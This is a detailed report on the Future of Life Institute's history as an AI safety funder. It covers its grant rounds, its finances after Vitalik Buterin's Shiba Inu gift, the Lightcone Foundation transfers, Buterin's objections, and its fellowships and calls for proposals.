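# The Future of Life Institute as a Funder of AI Safety

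## FLI and the funders of AI safety before 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists five founders: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. They launched FLI at MIT in May 2014. Its stated aim, in *Our mission*, is to steer technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks".

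FLI both campaigns and funds research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), in 2018 it collected signatures from more than 240 organisations and 3,100 people on a pledge not to build lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It also argued for a ban on these weapons at the United Nations, and worked with a California assemblyman on a resolution endorsing AI principles from one of its own conferences. That year it gave $2 million to ten research teams.

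AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, has received most of its money from a few rich donors. FLI became a possible counterweight to them only in 2021, when it received a very large gift of cryptocurrency. Before that it was a small organisation, and part of its income came from the funder that people now compare it with.

### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and ethicists. Tallinn alone paid for it. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, reported that most of the money was for technical work and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy.

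FLI turned the pledge into a request for proposals (RFP), a public call in which a funder names a subject and invites applications by a deadline. The text is still on FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page. FLI offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years. Small teams could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and a group setting up a centre for AI policy could ask for up to $2 million. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science. The research had to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI wanted work that the usual funders would pass over, and it warned that a project suited to its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation or a corporate lab.

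Applicants sent in a short summary, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel screened these and invited the stronger applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages (20 for a centre), due on 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence. A panel of scientists then ranked them by expected impact per dollar and adjusted budgets where necessary. Under this standard, a project that was unlikely to succeed could still rank well if its payoff was big enough. FLI announced the winners on 1 July.

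FLI ran its grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which legally owns the money while the account holder recommends where it should go. Because the community foundation paid the grants that FLI chose, the accounts are hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives spending of $2.9 million for the year, but FLI's Form 990, the yearly public tax return on which a US charity lists its income, assets and grants, shows only $1.7 million in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* database. Some of the grants were probably recorded in the community foundation's accounts instead.

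About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. FLI funded 37 of them, but its figures for the total awarded differ. The annual report's headline figure is $7.1 million and the programme page lists $6.5 million, while the 37 awards in the annual report's table add up to $6,704,830. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to just under $7.2 million, so the $7.1 million may be the budget rather than the sum of the awards.

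The number of grants has changed too. The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* page now lists 34 for 2015. Set side by side, the programme page and the old table differ by three entries:

- André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon: $200,000, for faster verification of AI that controls physical systems.
- Heather Roff at the University of Denver: $136,918, for a study of human control over autonomous weapons.
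- Francesca Rossi at Padova: $275,000, for work on ethical constraints in collective decisions.

FLI gives no reason for the gap. Thirty-seven is the better number, since the programme page still mentions 37 researchers and its list of results includes papers by Platzer and Rossi. For those two at least, it seems more likely that web entries were lost than that grants were cancelled.

The biggest award was $1.5 million, over a fifth of the total, to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy. Stuart Russell at Berkeley got the largest project grant, $342,727, for value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people want. His team proposed to treat this as a cooperative game in which the machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour, allowing for their mistakes and limited time to think. A paper on the idea, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement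 Learning*, appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project that tries to forecast when AI will match human abilities and how suddenly. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, estimated that this and $8,700 from an Oxford institute would support one part-time researcher until September 2016.

Roff's grant is the clearest example of FLI's two roles overlapping. In the same year FLI funded her research on human control over weapons, it helped launch an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

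### Open Philanthropy's part

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began as a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Paid staff make its decisions. A programme officer who specialises in a cause looks for grants, questions applicants and outside experts, and recommends a sum. For the early grants to FLI, staff also published their reasoning, including their doubts, their guess at whether someone else would have provided the money, and what they planned to check afterwards.

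GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how this worked. Howie Lempel, the programme officer, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an adviser and AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would not cover the good ones. Musk had capped his share at that sum and wanted $2 million spent each year for three years, so projects shorter than three years would leave part of the budget unspent. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the final panel meeting in June, focused on the proposals whose funding depended on its money, and settled on a grant of $1,186,000. They also got the costs of many shorter projects spread over more years so that Musk's money could cover them.

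GiveWell was happy with the winners but had concerns about parts of the process. FLI wanted both money and advice from Open Philanthropy, and GiveWell thought this made communication less frank. For example, the first round had significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimate had implied. FLI had also advised finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were too small to justify the paperwork, and few of the winning projects involved deep learning. In hindsight that gap was unlucky, since today's leading AI systems are all built on deep learning.

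Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before the funder's money arrived, and that six of those eight were going fairly well after a year. Amodei's seat on the review panel may have mattered as much as the money. He argued for 11 first-round proposals that would probably have failed without him, of which ten advanced and four won grants.

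By FLI's count, the programme led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and its grantees organised or took part in 87 workshops. These totals don't measure how much of the work depended on the grants, which Open Philanthropy had doubts about. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and Open Philanthropy's staff thought it somewhat likely that they would have done similar work anyway. The staff had also become more worried about academics presenting their existing research as safety research. However, they picked out four projects as especially likely to help the field grow and nine more that Open Philanthropy might have funded itself. Thirteen out of 37 seems respectable for a first attempt in a field that barely existed, although the staff had little confidence in these ratings and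 their employer had helped to pay for the programme.

### The 2018 round

FLI had held back $4 million of Musk's pledge for whichever areas turned out most promising, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. In 2018 it spent half of that, $2 million, on a second call for proposals, this time about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence rather than skill at one narrow task. The 181 teams that applied asked for $47 million in total. FLI funded ten of them, or about one in 18, compared with about one in eight in 2015.

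The largest grants listed in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) went to Allan Dafoe at Yale and Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, who received $276,000 each. Dafoe's programme was about governance: Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI firms, and whether anyone could verify an international agreement on AI. Hutter wanted to extend his mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent to cover how people could keep control of one.

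Owain Evans at Oxford got $225,000 for a more experimental project, described on the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page. It concerned one proposal for how a person could supervise a machine smarter than she is. She would call on many copies of an earlier, weaker version of the machine, so that the supervising team stays ahead of the system it supervises. This works only if hard reasoning can be split into many small, mostly separate pieces. The AI of 2018 was too weak to test that, so Evans planned to have people stand in for the copies and see which problems could be split this way.

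The two rounds account for about $8 million of Musk's $10 million. FLI lists no other grant programmes between then and 2021. In these years, FLI seems to have funded research when a donor gave it money to do so, and otherwise mostly campaigned.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Most of the money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes from Tallinn, a member of FLI's board. In *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it collects and evaluates applications, and donors use the results to decide where to give. Other donors sometimes contribute. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb was to fund a round with Tallinn in November 2021, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*.

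The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its main method the S-process. A group of recommenders studies the applicants, and each recommender estimates numerically how much good additional money would do at each organisation. A recommender might, for instance, put a high value on an organisation's first $100,000, which keeps it open, and a much lower value on its fifth $100,000. The funder also supplies estimates, and the recommended grants follow from both sets, as *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains. The recommenders don't vote, and an organisation can do well because one of them thinks highly of it, which should help unusual projects that a committee would decide against. At Open Philanthropy, by contrast, an applicant needs to convince the officer responsible for its field.

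For applicants who cannot wait for a funding round, SFF gives about 20 volunteers budgets totaling some $10 million, from which they can approve grants at any time of year. Aaronson (2022) wrote in the blog post *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to pass on to charities more or less as he saw fit.

### FLI's own accounts

FLI had far less money of its own than this. The table shows its Form 990 figures, from ProPublica, alongside the grants it received from Open Philanthropy.

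| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets | Grant from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 | – |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 | $1,186,000 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 | $100,000 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 | $100,000 |
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 | $250,000 (for two years) |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 | $100,000 |
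| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 | $176,000 |

The six grants in Open Philanthropy's database total $1,912,000. Every grant after 2015 was for general support, which a charity can spend on running costs as well as specific projects. However, Open Philanthropy meant one of the $100,000 grants mainly to help FLI run a call for technical research, apparently the 2018 one. The 2020 grant equaled more than a third of FLI's revenue that year. The EA Forum entry also lists $500,000 from SFF but gives no date.

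Open Philanthropy explained its first general grant to FLI, of $100,000, in its March 2016 write-up *Future of Life Institute*. Its staff had been impressed by the Puerto Rico conference and the number of good proposals that followed. They were less enthusiastic about FLI's news site, and they thought FLI's campaign to get universities and cities to stop investing in nuclear weapons makers was unlikely to change much. They made the grant anyway, partly to find out whether FLI could do good work on anything besides AI.

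At the end of 2020, FLI had savings worth about five years of spending at that year's low rate. It had little or no endowment, meaning money invested to pay for work over many years. Its investment income in 2020 was $654, and the rest of its revenue, $481,825, came from donations. Part of the 2021 gift now serves as an endowment, according to FLI's *Finances* page.

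## The Shiba Inu donation and where the money went

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, changed FLI with a gift of Shiba Inu tokens, a "meme coin" whose price depended largely on internet jokes. He hadn't bought the tokens or asked for them, and he expected FLI to get only a small fraction of what it eventually made from them.

### From tokens to cash

A developer using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu in August 2020 and sent half of the tokens to Buterin. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reports that Ryoshi reasoned the coin would survive and grow as long as Buterin didn't sell. The gift also served as advertising because, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, it let the developers tell buyers that Buterin owned half the supply.

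By early May 2021 Shiba Inu had a market value of more than $11 billion, and Buterin's share was worth billions on paper. On 12 May he sent over 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens and some other meme coins, together worth an estimated $1.2 billion, to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India. Shiba Inu's price then fell by 33%. Kris Marszalek, the head of the exchange Crypto.com, told McGregor and colleagues that there weren't enough buyers for 50 trillion tokens and that the fund would probably get much less than the estimated value.

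FLI had the same problem, because Buterin split his remaining tokens between it and CryptoRelief, according to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*. FLI's policy is to record gifts at their market value on arrival. Its 2021 Form 990, reproduced by the nonprofit database Intellispect, lists $670.5 million in contributions, including $665.9 million in noncash gifts, and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales. If that loss came from the tokens, FLI made at most about $542 million from them. It may have made less by the end of the year, when it still had $123.9 million in unspecified "other assets" that could have included unsold cryptocurrency.

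Buterin puts FLI's proceeds from selling the tokens at roughly $500 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026). He had expected $10 million to $25 million, presumably because he thought the price would collapse once FLI started selling. The better-known figure of more than $660 million was the tokens' value when FLI received them, and FLI never had that much to spend.

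### Five years of accounts

The table shows where the money went from there, in millions of dollars. Net assets are what FLI owns minus what it owes. The 2021 figures come from the tax return, and the rest come from FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022, *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024, and *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Year | Gifts received | Gifts from the Lightcone Foundation | Investment income, gains and losses | Grants made | Other spending | Net assets at year end |
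|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.53 | – | −119.8 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | – | −146.5 | 372.7 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.87 | 4.25 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.14 | 21.05 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 45.23 | 45.20 | 0.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 | 4.3 |

Nearly all of the money left FLI in 2022. Its investments lost $150.8 million that year, or 28% of what it had at the start. That figure includes only $4.4 million in interest and dividends. According to tax data on ProPublica, $90.0 million of the loss came from sales. The other $60.8 million was probably a fall in the value of assets that FLI still held or had transferred. Cryptocurrency and share prices dropped sharply in 2022, but the accounts don't break the loss down by investment.

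The $372.7 million in grants reduced FLI's funds much more, and most of the grants that can be identified went to charities it had just created.

### The 2022 grants

FLI's tax returns name the US organisations that receive its grants. The grant database Kindora reproduces 24 of these grants but dates 21 of them to 2025, which is wrong. FLI's returns for 2021 and 2024 account for three and twelve of them. That leaves nine, and Grantable, another database, counts five grants in 2022 and four in 2023. Only one way of dividing the nine fits Grantable's totals, and it gives this list for 2022:

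- Lightcone Foundation: $162,587,667, to establish it.
- Future of Life Foundation: $25,025,000, to establish and fund it.
- Improve the News Foundation: $2,950,000, for work on the "informational ecosystem".
- Biocomplexity Survival Alliance: $1,113,685, to launch Wise Ancestors, a conservation project that stores and sequences the DNA of species.
- Good Ventures Foundation: $161,865, for a fellowship programme in machine learning.

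The last grant reversed the usual direction of funding between FLI and Open Philanthropy's backers.

These five grants add up to $191.8 million. The remaining $180.9 million, nearly half of the year's total and more than the sum that set up the Lightcone Foundation, has no named recipient in either database. It may have gone abroad, though this is a guess. US charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule, and the summary of that schedule for FLI's 2024 return gives regions and amounts without naming the organisations.

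The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) gives total expenditure on "FLI activities" as $4.4 million, while the accounts show $379.0 million. The report describes a selection of grants, the largest of them $1.1 million, but omits the transfers to the two new foundations, so readers could not tell from it that FLI had moved hundreds of millions of dollars that year. It mentions Buterin's "large and unconditional donation" without giving an amount. The size of the gift got wider attention when Politico ran a story on it in March 2024, almost three years after the tokens arrived.

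### The Lightcone Foundation

The Lightcone Foundation is a grantmaking charity registered in Nevada. It has no connection to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. The foundation's first tax return, on the nonprofit database Siviq, shows that FLI gave it $112.6 million in publicly traded securities and about $50 million in other forms, presumably cash. It had no employees and made one grant in 2022, of $10 million, to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which had handled FLI's early research grants. The Lightcone Foundation ended the year with $147.7 million.

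Its board had four members: Max Tegmark as president, Anthony Aguirre as secretary, Meia Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, and Jaan Tallinn. All four were also FLI directors, and Viktoriya Krakovna was the only FLI director not on the board. The return listed one of the four as independent and reported a family relationship between the president and treasurer.

Legally, however, the foundation doesn't belong to FLI. It is a supporting organisation, a charity that exists to back another charity, and it backs the Future of Life Foundation. This sister charity of FLI starts new organisations. Cause IQ, a nonprofit database, lists Aguirre as its president and Chita-Tegmark as its treasurer.

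FLI has since become a supporting organisation of the Future of Life Foundation as well. According to its 2024 return, also on Siviq, FLI's mission is to support the foundation, which it had set up two years earlier. FLI counted all $17.4 million of its 2024 spending as support for the foundation, and Lightcone did the same with its $10 million grant in 2022. None of this money has to go to the foundation, since both charities describe the foundation's mission as the same as their own.

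Tax status probably explains the arrangement. A supporting organisation avoids being classed as a private foundation, which can happen to a US charity that gets almost all its money from one source. Private foundations have to follow stricter rules on payouts and on dealings with insiders.

Lightcone gave away about $46.0 million over the next two years. Kindora dates these grants to 2026, but the two that went to FLI match the non-cash gifts in FLI's accounts for 2023 and 2024, so the others probably belong to those years too. The recipients were:

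| Recipient | Total, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $25,300,000 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $10,750,000 |
| Improve the News Foundation | $8,003,000 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | $1,890,000 |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | $40,000 |

FLI's accounts list the Beneficial AI Foundation as a related organisation. Improve the News isn't on that list, but it benefited substantially from Buterin's gift. Counting three grants directly from FLI, it received $16.3 million between 2021 and 2024, nearly twice what FLI awarded to AI researchers in its 2015 and 2018 rounds combined. The stated purpose of the first grant was "improved truth-finding tools".

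In 2023 FLI gave Lightcone Foundation another $6.5 million, more than the $4.25 million it got back from the foundation, and ended the year with only $1.2 million. It's unclear why FLI would add to the foundation's funds while its own reserves were running out, since the stated purpose was just "to fund Lightcone Foundation".

The latest figure for Lightcone's assets is $174.4 million, probably from the end of 2024. This is more than it started with, despite the $46.0 million it gave in grants. Without investment gains or gifts from other donors, it would have had about $108 million, so roughly $66 million must have come from one or both of these sources.

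### An endowment outside FLI

At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had total assets of $5.7 million, enough for about six weeks at that year's rate of spending. According to its *Finances* page, FLI raised $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and covered the rest of its costs "out of our endowment". Its accounts record the endowment money as a $21.05 million grant from the Lightcone Foundation, a separate charity. FLI's directors also run the foundation, which explains why the same money is described in both ways. FLI campaigns and makes most of the visible grants but keeps little money itself, and the foundation sends more when it's needed.

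Lightcone sent FLI $45.2 million in 2025, and the auditors noted that one donor had supplied 99% of FLI's revenue. All other contributions came to less than $37,000. FLI reported no fundraising activities that year, so it does not seem to be trying very hard to find other donors.

Lightcone's 2025 grant to FLI equaled about a quarter of Lightcone's latest known assets. University endowments typically pay out around 5% a year so that they can last indefinitely. If Lightcone gave FLI this much every year, made no other grants, and earned nothing on its investments, it would run out of money in less than four years. Its investments have earned substantial returns so far, but at this rate it is still spending down the gift.

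FLI has also changed greatly since it received the tokens. It had four employees in 2021 and 29 in 2024. None of its directors drew a salary in 2020, but in 2022 it paid Tegmark $466,421 and Aguirre $391,144. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, nearly a hundred times what it spent in 2020.

Aguirre now sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including Lightcone, the Future of Life Foundation, and sister organisations for Europe and Asia. Some of these charities share staff and bills. At the end of 2025 the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other costs, and FLI owed it $430,343 for consultants.

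FLI argues that the gift protects its independence. Its board and staff decide its positions, and it accepts no donations from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. It says that no donor influences those positions except Tallinn, who sits on the board, and that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Its 2021 return supports part of this. FLI classed all $537.1 million of its net assets as free of donor restrictions, so Buterin had attached no conditions that he could later enforce. But hardly anyone outside FLI can hold it to account, because its directors, unlike those of a charity that has to raise money every year, seldom have to persuade anyone else that its work is worth paying for.

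### Buterin's objections

On 13 March 2026 Buterin published a long post on X to make clear that his donation to FLI didn't mean he agreed with its current political stance on AI, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. FLI had named its research fellowships after him, so people could easily have assumed he agreed.

Vitalik Buterin says FLI pitched him a broad plan for reducing existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He understood this as mainly a research programme. FLI then moved towards cultural and political campaigning about AI, and he no longer considers himself closely aligned with it.

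Buterin mainly worries that large, well-funded political campaigns have unintended effects. A campaign for AI safety could turn into pressure to ban open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and so entrench whichever side the rules favour. He thinks this could lead to authoritarian outcomes, or to a worldwide backlash if governments and corporations fight over who controls the technology. Blockonomi's *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws Support From Future of Life Institute* adds the concern that AI safety will lose its legitimacy if people see it as part of a rivalry between countries.

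He would rather see money go to better cybersecurity, trustworthy computer hardware and systems that detect pandemics early. These would make society harder to damage no matter who builds the most powerful AI, and they don't depend on winning a political fight.

FLI's accounts partly support what he said. Its spending on marketing and communications rose from $1.0 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. In its 2022 report, FLI also claimed an "instrumental role" in getting general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, into the EU's AI Act. An earlier draft of the Act had excluded them.

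But "pivot" is too strong a word. FLI was campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, six years before Buterin first donated, and he could have known that. Its reported lobbying spending grew from $89,004 in 2021 to $401,201 in 2024, when it was still only about 2% of total spending. Those figures leave out most public campaigning, which doesn't legally count as lobbying. Grants were still FLI's biggest expense in 2025, at $26.7 million, though some of that money may have paid for advocacy. FLI's highest-paid contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, which received $1.5 million for research and development on secure computing, close to what Buterin says he wants.

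The bigger change is in scale. FLI spent under half a million dollars in 2020, too little for its campaigning to cause the kind of harm Buterin fears. His gift made FLI large enough for that harm to be a real concern, and because he attached no conditions, he can do little now except disagree publicly.

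## How FLI gives money away: fellowships, calls for proposals and direct grants

In June 2021 the Future of Life Institute announced a $25 million, multi-year grants programme, funded with about a twentieth of the proceeds from the tokens Buterin had given it. The programme would fund projects through Shiba Inu Grants and people through Vitalik Buterin Fellowships. It covered AI alignment, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons, media bias that feeds nationalism, and almost any work that might help countries cooperate. FLI also considered high school summer programmes and college internships, but neither is on its current list of grant programmes.

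### Fellowships

The main fellowship is for PhD students. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, it covers five years of tuition and fees, with a possible extension, and a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada. Fellows also get $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. New students can apply before they have a university place, and FLI refunds shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. Current PhD students can apply if they have no other funding for the work.

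The work has to be "AI existential safety research", which FLI defines in two parts: analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and of which research could make that less likely, and technical research that could, if it succeeds, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, counts if it helps predict whether the system could behave catastrophically in a new situation. Stopping self-driving cars from crashing doesn't count, and neither does making AI more capable, unless the work is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

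The cost of a fellow depends mostly on tuition. If tuition and fees are $20,000 a year, five years cost $310,000: $100,000 for tuition and fees, $200,000 for the stipend and $10,000 for the research fund. At a private university charging $60,000 a year, the total is $510,000. The call, as reproduced in Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, doesn't make clear whether fellows get the $10,000 once or every year. Yearly payments would add $40,000 to either total, so a reasonable range is $310,000 to $550,000.

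The postdoctoral fellowship pays $80,000 a year and includes the same $10,000 research fund, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. In its 2021 announcement, FLI promised three years of funding, which would cost $250,000 to $270,000 per fellow. Applicants can come from any country, but according to Harvard's listing, they need a mentor at the host institution, usually a professor, who commits in writing to support their research.

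| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | – |
| 2026 | 3 | – |
| Total | 17 | 4 |

Nearly half of the PhD fellows joined in the first year. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's page listed 15 fellows, including Yawen Duan at Cambridge in the class of 2023. Duan is now at Oxford in the class of 2026, perhaps after postponing the award or changing programmes.

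FLI lists 15 papers as results of the PhD fellowship. Eleven are from the lab of Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Some of these fit FLI's own definition only loosely. One is about how countries moderate online content, and another tests whether language models lean democratic or authoritarian. Three other 2022 fellows, Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. FLI credits no papers to the other twelve fellows. Some of them have only just started, and FLI has probably not kept the list up to date, so it is poor evidence of what the fellowship has produced.

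Fellows also agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock options and bonuses, if they take a job within two years of finishing the fellowship at a company that is racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The money would go to a charity that they and FLI both accept. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the condition applies to their safety teams too. The wording gives no end date for the donations.

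FLI says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. The condition probably helps, since a student who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason not to criticise it. But companies like OpenAI have the most advanced models and employ many safety researchers, so a strong student who may want to work at one might turn the fellowship down. Whether the condition does more good than harm depends on FLI being right that joining even a safety team at one of these companies is bad for humanity on balance. Many people in the field would disagree with that view.

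In 2024 FLI added a PhD fellowship in US-China AI governance, which extended the scheme from technical research to policy. FLI's dated list of programmes suggests the fellowship opened that September.

FLI runs the Buterin fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, its related charity. At the end of 2025 the foundation owed FLI $163,034 for payroll and other costs. Some fellowship costs may therefore be in the foundation's accounts rather than FLI's.

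All three fellowships are now closed. FLI's *Fellowships* page says FLI will take no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction, and gives no reopening date. The decision is hard to reconcile with FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), published that May, which called the field underfunded and saw "significant potential" to expand grantmaking. A lack of money doesn't seem to be the reason, since two or three new PhD fellows a year would cost at most $1.7 million over five years, and FLI spent more than three times that on marketing and communications in 2025.

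### Calls for proposals

Most of FLI's other competitive grants come from RFPs, and the subjects have moved steadily away from technical research.

| Call | Application deadline | Budget | Size of each grant | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war research | November 2022 | At least $3 million | $100,000–$500,000 expected | 10 |
| Problem-solving AI and global institutions | 2024 | $240,000 awarded | $15,000 | 16 |
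| Power concentration | July and October 2024 | Up to $4 million | $100,000–$500,000 expected | 13 |
| Multistakeholder engagement | February 2025 | Up to $5 million | – | – |
| Religious projects | February 2026 | Up to $1.5 million | $30,000–$300,000 | 16 |

The nuclear call most resembled a conventional science programme. The Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear War Research* page describes a two-stage expert review that closely followed the one FLI used in 2015, including the ranking by impact per dollar. FLI wanted research on the effects of nuclear weapons, not on how to reduce the damage.

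Several of the ten projects concern nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. One team had already used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model to estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the US and Russia more than 5 billion. It planned to use FLI's money to run several climate and crop models and to add factors such as fertiliser shortages, radioactive contamination and farmers switching crops. Another team would calculate how much ozone would be lost to chlorine and bromine from burning plastics and flame retardants. Some of this work could lower the estimates of harm, which is a good sign in research funded by an organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

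The 2024 grants for "problem-solving AI" were much smaller. The Future of Life Institute (2024) chose 16 from 130 applicants in 39 countries and gave each $15,000, which paid for a paper rather than a research programme. Ten recipients wrote about AI's possible effects on poverty, health, energy or climate, including its role in reducing deaths in childbirth. The other six designed institutions to govern AGI, including a treaty banning misaligned AGI and a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together.

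The call on power concentration offered more money for a vaguer problem, the risk that AI could leave a few companies, governments or people in control of almost everything. According to the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* page, outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially and a panel ranked them. If FLI spent the full $4 million, the 13 winners received an average of about $308,000.

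Some of those projects are technical. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, plans to run its own call for research on safeguards that people can't easily strip out of AI models they have downloaded. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, plans to simulate social settings and test defences against AI that manipulates public debate. Other projects are journalism or policy research. CalMatters and The Markup, for example, plan to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.

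The two most recent calls are mainly for outreach. Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a copy of FLI's 2025 call, describes projects to "engage, educate, and activate" interest groups and the public. Under FLI's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, applicants had to propose moral red lines for AI, and FLI preferred projects that could have an effect within a year. The 16 winning projects include a declaration by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, training for Reform rabbis, and a Wheaton College course for pastors on the dangers of AI companions. The grants averaged at most about $94,000. FLI barred the winners from spending the money on lobbying, but their projects are still much closer to movement-building than to research.

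The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't accept unsolicited requests, so independent researchers have to wait for a call on a suitable subject. FLI normally pays only nonprofit institutions. A researcher without one needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages the grant on their behalf, and FLI caps overhead at 15%. The fellowships are closed and FLI's grantmaking page lists no open programmes, so independent AI safety researchers currently have nothing to apply for.

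### Direct grants

FLI also chooses some organisations without a public competition. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page describes eight of these grants:

- CARMA, which does research and advocacy on the risks of advanced AI: general support.
- The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI: general support.
- The Talos Fellowship: starting careers in European AI policy.
- "Unmasking AI": reporting on threats from AI and on Big Tech's relations with governments.
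- HITRECORD, a film and television producer: digital content about AI risk.
- The Institute for Family Studies: a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project.
- The Foresight Institute: hopeful visions of the future.
- The Faith Matters Foundation: a Utah initiative on the ethics and spiritual meaning of AI.

None of these is mainly a technical research project, although CARMA and the association could spend some of their general support on one. FLI gives the amounts for three of them on separate pages: $550,000 in *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), $485,000 in *Foresight Institute* (2026) and $174,000 in *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies grant would have paid for at least one PhD fellow for five years. In May 2026 FLI also announced, in *AI Narrative Project* (2026), a $250,000 grant to get storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

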